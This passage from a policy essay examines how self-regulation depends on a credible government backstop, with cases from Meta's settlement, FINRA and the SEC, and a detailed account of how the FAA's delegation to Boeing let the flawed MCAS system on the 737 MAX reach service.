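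Parts of the settlement go further than legislation probably could. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports criticism that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute imposed them. Meta could agree to them to settle a lawsuit in which the states wanted roughly $200 billion. A Delaware court had ruled in March that Meta's insurers didn't have to cover these claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As L.A. jury deliberates, another social media lawsuit ends in $375 million* (2026).

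The settlement also doesn't restrict infinite scroll or bind Meta's competitors. A teenager whom Instagram locks out at midnight can open TikTok. Meta then loses advertising revenue without the teenager getting any more sleep, so it wants its rivals to accept the same limits. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap do, the daily limit on Meta's apps will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta will then also owe most of the remaining $5 billion if the richest of those rivals pay the states comparable sums.

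## The threat of law behind self-regulation

Meta accepted limits on teenagers' use of its apps only after US states took it to trial. Supporters of self-regulation often argue that governments needn't go that far, because firms will restrain themselves if they believe a law is coming. William O. Douglas, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission in the late 1930s, compared the government's role to a clean, loaded shotgun kept behind the door in the hope that nobody would have to use it.

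Douglas had tried this on the New York Stock Exchange, which brokers ran as a private club. In late 1937 he told the exchange to reorganise itself or the SEC would step in. Resistance collapsed the following March, when it emerged that Richard Whitney, a former president of the exchange, had been stealing from customers and from a fund for the families of dead members. Within months the exchange hired its first salaried president and added representatives of the public to its board.

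### Why a weak state makes for weak self-regulation

The argument assumes that firms will accept a cost now to avoid a bigger one later. In the earlier example of five firms, a precaution that cost each firm $100 million a year saved it only $60 million, so their industry body wouldn't require it. If a law imposed the same precaution in a clumsier form that cost $160 million, each firm would be $100 million a year worse off, compared with $40 million if it took the precaution voluntarily. If voluntary action removes the threat of a law, the firms should take the precaution whenever they think the chance of a law is above 40 percent.

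The firms also have to believe the threat. A legislature that rarely passes anything, or an agency with no inspectors, hardly changes their calculation.

On this argument, self-regulation depends on capable government, though people often present it as a substitute. If a budget cut or an election lowers the firms' estimate of the chance of a law from 50 percent to 20 percent, they will drop the precaution, even though it is as useful as before.

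The threat of law matters most when the harm falls on people outside the industry, since firms already have some reason to prevent accidents that hurt the whole industry. The threat can help with those accidents too, as it did at Peach Bottom.

### Just enough to stop a law

A less flattering reading is that firms restrain themselves just enough to stop a law that would have done more. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of this. Its central assumption is that getting a law passed is expensive for its supporters, who have to inform themselves, organise and lobby.

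In a hypothetical case, a strict law would be worth $100 million a year to the people living near a group of factories, and campaigning for it would cost them $30 million a year. If the factories do nothing, the residents campaign and end up $70 million better off. But if the factories first volunteer a clean-up worth $71 million to the residents, the law would add only $29 million, which is less than the campaign costs. The residents then have no reason to campaign, and the factories avoid the most expensive part of the clean-up.

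The residents in this example are $1 million better off than if they had campaigned for a law and won, and nobody has spent money on a campaign. Stopping a law can therefore be good for everyone. However, the size of the voluntary clean-up depends on how easily the residents could get a law. If campaigning cost them $90 million, a clean-up worth $11 million would be enough to stop them from campaigning. If it cost more than $100 million, the factories wouldn't need to offer anything.

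Maxwell and colleagues also looked at American data on toxic releases, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases more where membership was higher. Places with many conservationists may differ in other ways, such as having customers or employees who care about pollution, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the threat.

Both readings predict that firms do more when the threat of law grows, so evidence of that pattern can't settle which is right. They disagree about what would have happened without the voluntary programme. Even a modest programme is a gain if no law was coming, but if a strict law was likely, the programme may have left the public with less protection than the law would have given.

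The model also assumes that people judge the voluntary programme correctly. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Full membership is also the best protection against free riding, so it makes a programme both more effective and better at holding off a law.

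These experiments measured what people wanted, but legislation also depends on much else. For example, Europe adopted the Digital Services Act even though it already had a voluntary code on hate speech. The model also leaves out people who can't campaign at all. The Rohingya had no means of getting a law passed in California or Washington, so Facebook had no need to offer them anything.

### Inspections and explicit threats

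Firms can easily promise to behave well, so it matters whether they keep the promise. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see when a commitment to self-regulate led to better compliance.

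Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely to when they had made those commitments under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through.

The result for explicit threats seems to count against the backstop argument, but it has plausible explanations. A company that signs up because the agency threatened it may only want to end the threat, and signing does that, whereas regular inspections continue after it signs. Regulators also tend to threaten companies they already distrust, so some of the difference may come from which companies they threatened.

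A related paper by the same researchers measured abnormal events that released toxic pollution. According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), such events declined on average at plants that committed to police themselves, and regulators scrutinized those plants less. The researchers found strong evidence of both effects among plants with clean records, but none among plants with worse records.

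Self-policing seems to save regulators effort on companies that already behaved fairly well, but Short and Toffel conclude that it can't replace traditional enforcement. The plants worked under a law backed by inspectors and penalties, so we can infer little from the results about promises companies make where no such law exists.

### How FINRA works

In American finance, the SEC oversees FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body, so the threat of government action is built into the system. Thomas, a law student who describes this arrangement, wants a similar body for AI.

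Every brokerage firm and registered broker must belong to FINRA to trade securities, and more than 3,000 firms do. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, so it doesn't depend on Congress for money and can hire at market wages. The SEC currently requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. Even so, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) describes a worry about "composition drift", in which public members' own conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities.

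FINRA writes rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and staff supervision. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the public then has 60 days to comment and the SEC can reverse it. A major revision first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months.

FINRA can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or expel it. In 2015 it imposed $95.1 million in fines, ordered more than $96 million in restitution, and expelled 31 of its nearly 4,000 member firms. It also barred 496 people, or about one broker in 1,300. A broker whom FINRA bars has to leave the profession, whereas a chemical company can stay in business after leaving its trade association.

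FINRA's fines are less frightening to a large firm. It imposed its largest, $57 million, on the trading app Robinhood in 2021 for misleading customers and other failures. In March 2025 it fined Robinhood another $26 million, less than 1 percent of the company's revenue the year before. FINRA has also rarely punished investment bankers, as opposed to ordinary brokers, even between January 2008 and June 2013, a period that included the worst of the financial crisis.

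### Why an industry body goes easy on its members

An industry body has a reason to investigate too little, even if its staff are diligent and honest. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a body that polices fraud but tries to maximise its members' welfare. In the model, the body investigates less often than customers would choose, which gives members market power even though they compete.

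Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, assigned numbers to the model for a laboratory experiment. A broker invests a client's money, which returns either 200 or 20. The client can't see which, so a dishonest broker can report 20 when the return was 200 and keep the other 180.

The client can keep the broker honest through the threat of punishment or by paying a bonus for reporting a good result. If nobody investigates, the bonus must be 180. If a broker who lies has a one-in-three chance of being caught and losing everything, lying is worth 120 on average, so a bonus of 120 is enough. If the chance is two in three, the bonus can fall to 60. Brokers who dislike risk would settle for less. Clients therefore pay more when there are fewer investigations, even if no broker ever steals from them. The industry body won't cut investigations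 to zero, because clients with better uses for their money would leave.

A government that cares about clients changes what the industry body chooses. In the experiment's main version, a government investigation costs four times as much as one by the industry body, and the government decides after seeing what the body has done. The table shows the resulting gains in points.

| Chance that the industry body investigates | Gains with no government | Government's best response | Gains after that response |
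|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Members 10, clients 1 | Investigate 67% | Members 8, clients 6 |
| 32% | Members 17, clients 7 | Investigate another 32% | Members 10, clients 9 |
| 67% | Members 11, clients 13 | Do nothing | Members 11, clients 13 |

With no government, the body picks 32 percent, because its members gain most there. With a government behind it, that choice would bring in expensive public investigators. Clients would have to pay for them, and some would leave, so members now do best at 67 percent. The clients' gain rises from 7 to 13, although the government never investigates anyone. This illustrates DeMarzo and colleagues' conclusion that the threat leads the body to enforce just enough to pre-empt the government.

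In the same calculation, if the government is weaker and its investigations cost 55 instead of 40, the industry body can keep it from stepping in by investigating only 54 percent of the time. Members then gain 14 and clients gain 11.

The threat isn't always enough by itself. In another version, where good investments are twice as common, lax enforcement is so profitable that the self-regulatory body investigates only 37 percent of the time, and the government has to investigate another 37 percent.

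Van Koten and Ortmann report that people playing the two roles behaved as the model predicted. But the players could see all the payoffs, and the rules required the government to act in clients' interests after seeing exactly how often the industry body investigated. Real governments may not know how lax an industry body is, and they may listen to its members more than to clients.

A scandal in the 1990s looks much like the model. The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, was responsible for the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers in many leading shares almost never used odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. A 25-cent gap cost an investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares $125 more than a 12.5-cent gap would have. The association,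 whose members profited, had let the practice continue. The SEC censured the association in 1996, and Thomas says the scandal led the SEC to demand more public members on the boards of such organizations.

More enforcement by an industry body isn't always good for clients. Clients can also discipline brokers by taking their business elsewhere after a bad result, which costs little but punishes honest brokers who were unlucky. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) found that an industry body's investigations can crowd out these penalties to reputation and leave clients worse off.

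### What two layers of oversight missed

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, until he confessed in December 2008. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, points out that for most of the scheme his firm was registered only as a broker, so FINRA and its predecessor had clear authority over it. FINRA's internal report on another huge fraud, by the Texas financier Allen Stanford, found that FINRA had failed to respond properly to five credible tips, including one from the SEC.

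The SEC hardly did better. Its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff over 16 years but never uncovered the fraud. So these cases are poor evidence that direct government regulation would have protected investors.

They are better evidence that two overseers can each rely too much on the other. The Mercatus Center cites a Government Accountability Office report that found the SEC's oversight of FINRA lacking, and argues that the SEC loses touch with the industry when FINRA does the everyday work of writing rules, examining firms and disciplining them. An SEC official who has never examined a broker may struggle to tell whether FINRA's examiners are any good.

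In *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argues that FINRA is no longer really self-regulation. She writes that its board doesn't answer to the industry, and that it has broad governmental powers without the public accountability that government agencies face. She has a point that "self-regulation" is the wrong name, but the changes that loosened the industry's control, such as the public majority on the board, were partly responses to problems that arose when brokers had more control.

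### The investment banks that could opt out

In 2004 the SEC began to supervise America's five largest independent investment banks (Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley). It already regulated their brokerage businesses, but Congress had given no agency the power to force supervision on their parent companies. The banks volunteered for supervision, partly because the European Union would otherwise have imposed its own. In return, the SEC let their brokerages use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed.

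By the end of September 2008, none of the five was still an independent investment bank. JPMorgan Chase had bought Bear Stearns with help from the Federal Reserve, Lehman had gone bankrupt, and Merrill had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies, which put them under the Federal Reserve's supervision. On 26 September the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and said the crisis had made clear that voluntary regulation doesn't work. He thought the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme from the start.

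Cox had an obvious reason to blame the programme's design instead of his agency. The SEC's inspector general found that staff had seen warning signs at Bear Stearns, including heavy borrowing and a concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made the firm reduce those risks. That October, The New York Times reported that the SEC had assigned seven people to examine parent companies with more than $4 trillion in combined assets.

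Several of the banks had been about as indebted in the late 1990s, so the popular claim that the programme caused the crisis by letting them borrow far more than before goes too far. But the programme did give them an official supervisor that was in no position to restrain them, and anyone who proposed a stricter law before 2008 would have been told that the SEC was already supervising the banks.

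### Power, staff and political will

The investment banks' supervisor lacked the legal power to keep them in the programme, but power alone wouldn't have been enough. The Federal Reserve had full authority over Citigroup's parent company, and taxpayers still had to rescue it. To be a credible backstop, a regulator also needs staff who understand the product and can see inside the firm. Even if they rarely intervene, they need that knowledge and access to tell a good industry body from a lax one. The Council on Foreign Relations raises the same problem for a proposed American AI regulator modelled on FINRA, since AI companies currently decide what outsiders may test and employ most of the people who could do the testing.

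Political will is the hardest part to secure in advance. In 2000 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, tried to stop accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, because he feared that auditors wouldn't challenge such valuable clients. The firms lobbied hard, members of Congress threatened the SEC's budget, and Levitt settled for a weaker rule that relied largely on disclosure. The SEC still had its legal powers and its accountants, but the firms had learned that Congress would protect them.

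In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The accounting profession checked quality by having the large firms review each other, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report a few weeks after Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In July 2002, Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients and created a board under the SEC to inspect auditors.

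## How the FAA's delegation to Boeing failed on the 737 MAX

The SEC couldn't make the investment banks stay under its supervision. The FAA, which regulates aviation, doesn't have that problem, because American airlines may not carry passengers in an airliner it hasn't certified. But it let Boeing's own employees make many of the safety findings for the 737 MAX. In March 2017, it certified the aircraft without fully understanding software that later helped cause two crashes.

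### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA delegate to qualified people outside the government the examinations, tests and inspections needed to issue a certificate. Most of the world's aviation authorities do the same to draw on more experts, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities carried out the review after the crashes.

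For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers to act on its behalf, and they reported to FAA staff. In 2009 Boeing came under a newer system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA now delegates to the company, which chooses, manages and pays the people who act for the FAA. During the MAX programme, the vice president for safety and compliance at Boeing's airliner division also ran its ODA.

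These delegates can approve certification plans and test results, and find that part of a design complies with the regulations. The FAA decides which findings to make itself, and it issues the final certificate. On the MAX, it let Boeing's ODA accept about 40 percent of the certification plans from the start and handed over more as the project went on. As far as the review team could tell, the FAA didn't commonly let companies accept their own plans.

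Boeing's ODA had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, or about one engineer for every 60 people in the ODA. The office also had to make the findings the FAA had not delegated, on five families of Boeing aircraft. It assigned two technical staff to each family, and some of them were new engineers with little experience of the work.

A delegate with a concern had to try to settle it inside Boeing first. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with the FAA only to understand one of the agency's documented methods of showing compliance, and the delegate then had to summarize the conversation for the ODA.

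### How MCAS grew

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that this led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), so that the aircraft would still handle like the older models. MCAS is software that tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor shows the nose is too high relative to the oncoming air. The MAX has one of these angle-of-attack sensors on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

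Boeing first wanted MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever make. The software could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a stronger MCAS that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing didn't then analyse what would happen if parts of the new version failed, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

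Hours after that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove mentions of MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House investigators couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

Boeing had a large financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It wanted pilots who flew the older 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. Under a contract from December 2011, it had to cut the price of every MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million, or nearly $400 million if Southwest used all its options.

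In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the meeting minutes, if they presented it as new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's delegates agreed with the plan.

Other delegates asked the right questions about MCAS. In 2015 one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a delegate raised concerns about false sensor readings and about MCAS working against the pilot. Boeing's test pilots discounted these concerns, and House investigators found that the delegate hadn't passed them to the FAA. Another engineer asked whether it was a safety issue that MCAS could activate repeatedly. A colleague thought it wasn't, but added that a pilot who kept fighting the system could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.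 In both crashes, MCAS activated repeatedly while the pilots fought it, and the stabiliser ended up badly out of position.

Teal told the investigators that when he approved the redesign he didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him.

### Four seconds to respond

Boeing accepted a single sensor because it assumed pilots would quickly correct any MCAS error. FAA guidance for test flights commonly allows one second for a pilot to notice a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome.

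The stronger MCAS needed just over nine seconds to move the full 2.5 degrees, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face all of it, and MCAS could then start again. In November 2012, more than three years before Boeing made MCAS stronger, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four delegates knew about it, but the House investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. Boeing pointed out that no rule required it to share those documents.

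The assumption mattered because it determined how severe an MCAS failure was judged to be. Regulators grade failures by their likely effect and limit how often each grade may occur. The last column applies these limits to an imaginary fleet of 4,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Grade | Likely effect | Limit | Failures the limit would allow in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | More work for the crew and a smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | 120 a year |
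| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, and perhaps a few deaths | 1 in 10 million flight hours | About 1 a year |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | About 1 every 83 years |

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in an extreme manoeuvre. Its own simulator test suggested that the movement would be "catastrophic" if the pilot reacted more slowly than Boeing assumed. With that rating, Boeing would have had to make MCAS compare the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, because the rules don't let any single failure cause a catastrophe. Boeing had already done this in an earlier version of MCAS on an Air Force tanker.

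Even the limit for hazardous failures was easier to meet than it looked. Boeing multiplied the chance of a failure by the chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range at the time, which it put at 1 in 1,000. So MCAS could fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet a limit of once in 10 million hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights and didn't belong in this calculation.

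The FAA's guidance was partly to blame. The review team found no studies that supported the four-second figure. The three seconds allowed for reacting dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The guidance also describes test pilots, who know exactly which failure is coming. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the problem.

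The issue came up again when Boeing sought approval to return the MAX to service. The Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, investigated and concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### What the FAA knew

The FAA had heard of MCAS, but different parts of the agency knew different things about it. In 2020, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General compiled a timeline of the certification. According to Courthouse News, it found that FAA staff involved in flight testing knew about the changes to MCAS, but the FAA engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft didn't. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing never submitted certification documents describing the changes, including the large increase in the system's power to lower the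 nose.

The documents the FAA did receive were hard to use. Under the Changed Product Rule, a new version of an old aircraft has to meet current standards mainly in the parts that have changed or that the changes affect. The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, so many of the MAX's documents were revisions of older ones, with the description of MCAS scattered among them. Boeing sent only a summary of its hazard analysis, and not until the FAA was about to authorise official test flights, which was too late to influence the design. The ten-second result and the assumptions behind the grades stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

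The FAA tries to concentrate on the greatest risks, and it relied on Boeing's description to identify them. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modest change to speed trim, so MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" for the agency, according to the timeline quoted in ARY News' *Boeing kept authorities in the dark on key 737 MAX design changes*. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reports that FAA officials concentrated instead on the larger engines and the changed landing gear.

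The FAA at first kept approval of the MCAS safety documents for its own staff, but later in the project it delegated this to Boeing. The review team believed that if the FAA had stayed involved, it would probably have forced changes that made the design safer. Engineers who knew all the details would likely have demanded a formal study of the unusual way MCAS used the stabiliser, which might have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column.

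### Two crashes and a risk estimate

On 28 October 2018, a newly installed angle-of-attack sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air MAX bound for Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had cut the power to the stabiliser. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

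On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling airlines to add a procedure for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. The directive didn't mention MCAS. In December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

If the fleet flew for 45 years and the crashes were spread evenly, there would be one every three years, which is an extraordinarily high rate for a single known fault in modern airliners. The risk might still have looked acceptable, because that rate implies only about a 10 percent chance of a crash in the next four months. The true figure would have been lower, since few of the aircraft were in service yet, and the FAA expected its directive to reduce the risk further. But the FAA was again relying on pilots, days or weeks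 after a crew had failed to respond as Boeing assumed.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in six minutes. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser, following the procedure, but couldn't move it back by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that the force needed to turn the manual wheel rises with speed and with how far the stabiliser has moved. The crew restored the power and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, which brought the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

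The airlines' pilots and mechanics made mistakes too. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and a Florida repair shop had rebuilt the faulty sensor without following proper procedures. The FAA later closed the shop for this. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and a certified airliner has to be safe for ordinary crews to fly.

The FAA (2022) lists three faults in MCAS first among the safety issues that Boeing had to resolve: its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing employees had discussed the first two before the FAA certified the aircraft.

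### Pressure on the delegates

In November 2016, as certification neared its end, Boeing surveyed its delegates. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The true share under pressure could be lower or higher, since those delegates may have been more likely to answer or more afraid to. But the FAA's own office also found undue pressure when it interviewed Boeing's delegates.

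The problem extended beyond Boeing. An engineer working on General Electric engines told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass the same tests.

The MAX was meant to have an alert, separate from MCAS, that warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing realised that the alert didn't work on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. A delegate agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and neither the delegate nor Boeing told the FAA. Boeing didn't tell the airlines either, and a year after discovering the fault it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. The FAA didn't consider the alert necessary for safety, but the law required every aircraft to have a working one because it was part of the approved design.

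Some of these silences broke no rule. Boeing's delegates had no reporting duty like the one in Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation.

The penalties for pressuring delegates were also small. In 2021 Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases in which the FAA alleged interference with delegates, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. It paid another $5.4 million for breaking an earlier settlement. The $1.21 million is little more than the discount Boeing would have owed Southwest on a single aircraft. An expert panel later reported to the FAA that some delegates still questioned whether they could raise safety concerns without retaliation.

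### Was delegation to blame?

In January 2020, the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020) gave the transportation secretary a much more favourable assessment. It defended delegation as an effective part of a system with an excellent safety record and warned against radical changes.

American airlines did have an excellent safety record, with one passenger death in an accident in more than ten years, and the FAA had used delegates throughout. But many of the airliners flying in that decade had been certified before 2009, while Boeing's delegates still reported to FAA staff, so their safety is better evidence for that arrangement than for the ODA.

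Two leading Republicans on the House committee argued that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions had been wrong (Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020)). The Department of Transportation OIG agreed in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but found that the FAA hadn't fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's ODA structure didn't give the delegates enough independence. The committee's Democratic staff concluded that the rules themselves were flawed, because an aircraft that complied with them had crashed twice in five months.

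If the FAA had delegated nothing, its engineers would have reviewed MCAS themselves, but from documents that still described the weaker version. They might have asked better questions, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought they would have, but an overworked office could also have approved a system that sounded minor. Ending delegation without getting better information from Boeing might therefore have changed little.

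If the FAA had delegated just as much, but delegates had been required to report safety concerns and had no reason to fear their managers, the FAA could have heard about the slow test pilot and the plan to play down MCAS by 2013, the single sensor in 2015 and the repeated activations in 2016. This would probably have done more good than delegating less. The review team likewise wrote that the extent of delegation doesn't compromise safety by itself, provided the FAA stays adequately involved.

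The Special Committee was probably right that delegation can work, but the version at Boeing contributed to the disaster. Pressure over cost and schedule gave Boeing a reason to make MCAS look minor, and because it looked minor, the FAA delegated its review to Boeing. The delegates who knew that MCAS was not minor worked for the company that wanted to avoid drawing attention to it. The same commercial pressure would have been much less dangerous if the FAA's representatives had reported to the FAA.

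Better information alone would not have been enough, because FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts. On Boeing's 787, they overruled specialists who objected to a change to its lightning protection. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 49 percent of respondents believed the agency wouldn't address safety concerns, and 43 percent thought it delegated too much to industry.

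### Why Boeing's own losses didn't prevent it

The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). In January 2020, Boeing had estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. In 2021, it also agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

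If a safer MCAS had led the FAA to require simulator training, Boeing would have owed Southwest at most about $400 million. With $18 billion at stake, spending that much makes sense if it lowers the chance of disaster by just over two percentage points. Other customers might have wanted discounts too, and a delay would have reduced sales, but the precaution would have been well worth the money even at several times the price.

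Boeing's leaders didn't make this comparison, because they thought the chance of disaster was close to zero. The company's safety analysis gave them that impression, and the chief project engineer didn't know the facts that contradicted it. A large potential loss makes a firm careful only about dangers its decision-makers know about.

They did know about the schedule. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which Leverkuhn called an "excitement generator". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the MAX's electronics to save money. The next year it rejected an engineer's request for a computed airspeed reading that pilots could check against their instruments, partly because this might have led to simulator training. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft, though his concerns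 were about assembly rather than MCAS. He testified that when he suggested halting production, as the military would, the general manager replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation.

The people who met the schedule benefited from doing so. Boeing gave Teal company stock after the MAX's first flight in 2016 for keeping the programme on time. He had moved to the 777X programme by the end of 2017, and Leverkuhn took another post in July 2018, three months before the first crash. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job over the crashes but left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits.

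Nuclear operators watched each other because an accident at one would hurt them all. Airbus, Boeing's main rival, had no such reason to worry about the MAX. It delivered more than twice as many airliners as Boeing in 2019, and it would have gained nothing by sending engineers to look for faults in Boeing's design, even if Boeing had let them in.

Airlines had more reason to care about safety, since their passengers and crews would be on board. But Southwest used its bargaining power to secure a discount from Boeing if its pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing another reason to avoid that training. Southwest couldn't have weighed the danger against the savings, because Boeing had taken MCAS out of the manual.

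## When delegated certification can work

The FAA cannot realistically certify a modern airliner without the manufacturer's engineers. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a travel blog's defence of delegation, says the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. Most of Boeing's engineers don't work on certification, but if one in twenty did, they would still outnumber the FAA's by five to one. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* cites a 2013 government report finding that people outside the FAA did more than 90 percent of certification tasks. Like other public inspectorates, the FAA also struggles to match industry salaries.

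Flying became much safer while regulators delegated certification work. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres of MIT estimate that between 1968 and 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight worldwide. Between 2018 and 2022, one died for every 13.7 million, despite both 737 MAX crashes.

These figures show that a very safe system can delegate most of its certification work. Better engines, cockpit warnings and pilot training all helped make flying safer, so the improvement can't be credited to delegation on this evidence.

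### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress kept delegation after the MAX crashes but tightened its terms. In October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash, it had told the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions in a company's approved manual to that company, with some exceptions. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 removed that instruction, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

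The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how systems like MCAS, which move the flight controls without a pilot's command, can fail. Before the Act, Boeing could argue that no rule required it to share its simulator results.

The FAA must now approve each new delegate, whereas Boeing used to choose its own. A company may appoint someone provisionally for up to 30 days, but only if the FAA is satisfied that the company has ways to keep provisional delegates' findings reliable. The Act also makes it unlawful to put undue pressure on delegates or give them work that conflicts with their certification duties, according to Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform* reports that supervisors who do so face civil penalties. It also reports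 that the FAA must appoint safety advisers to stay in touch with delegates throughout a project, which gives delegates someone at the agency to call with a concern.

These changes address much of what went wrong on the MAX, but Boeing still employs the delegates and sets their pay.

### The door plug

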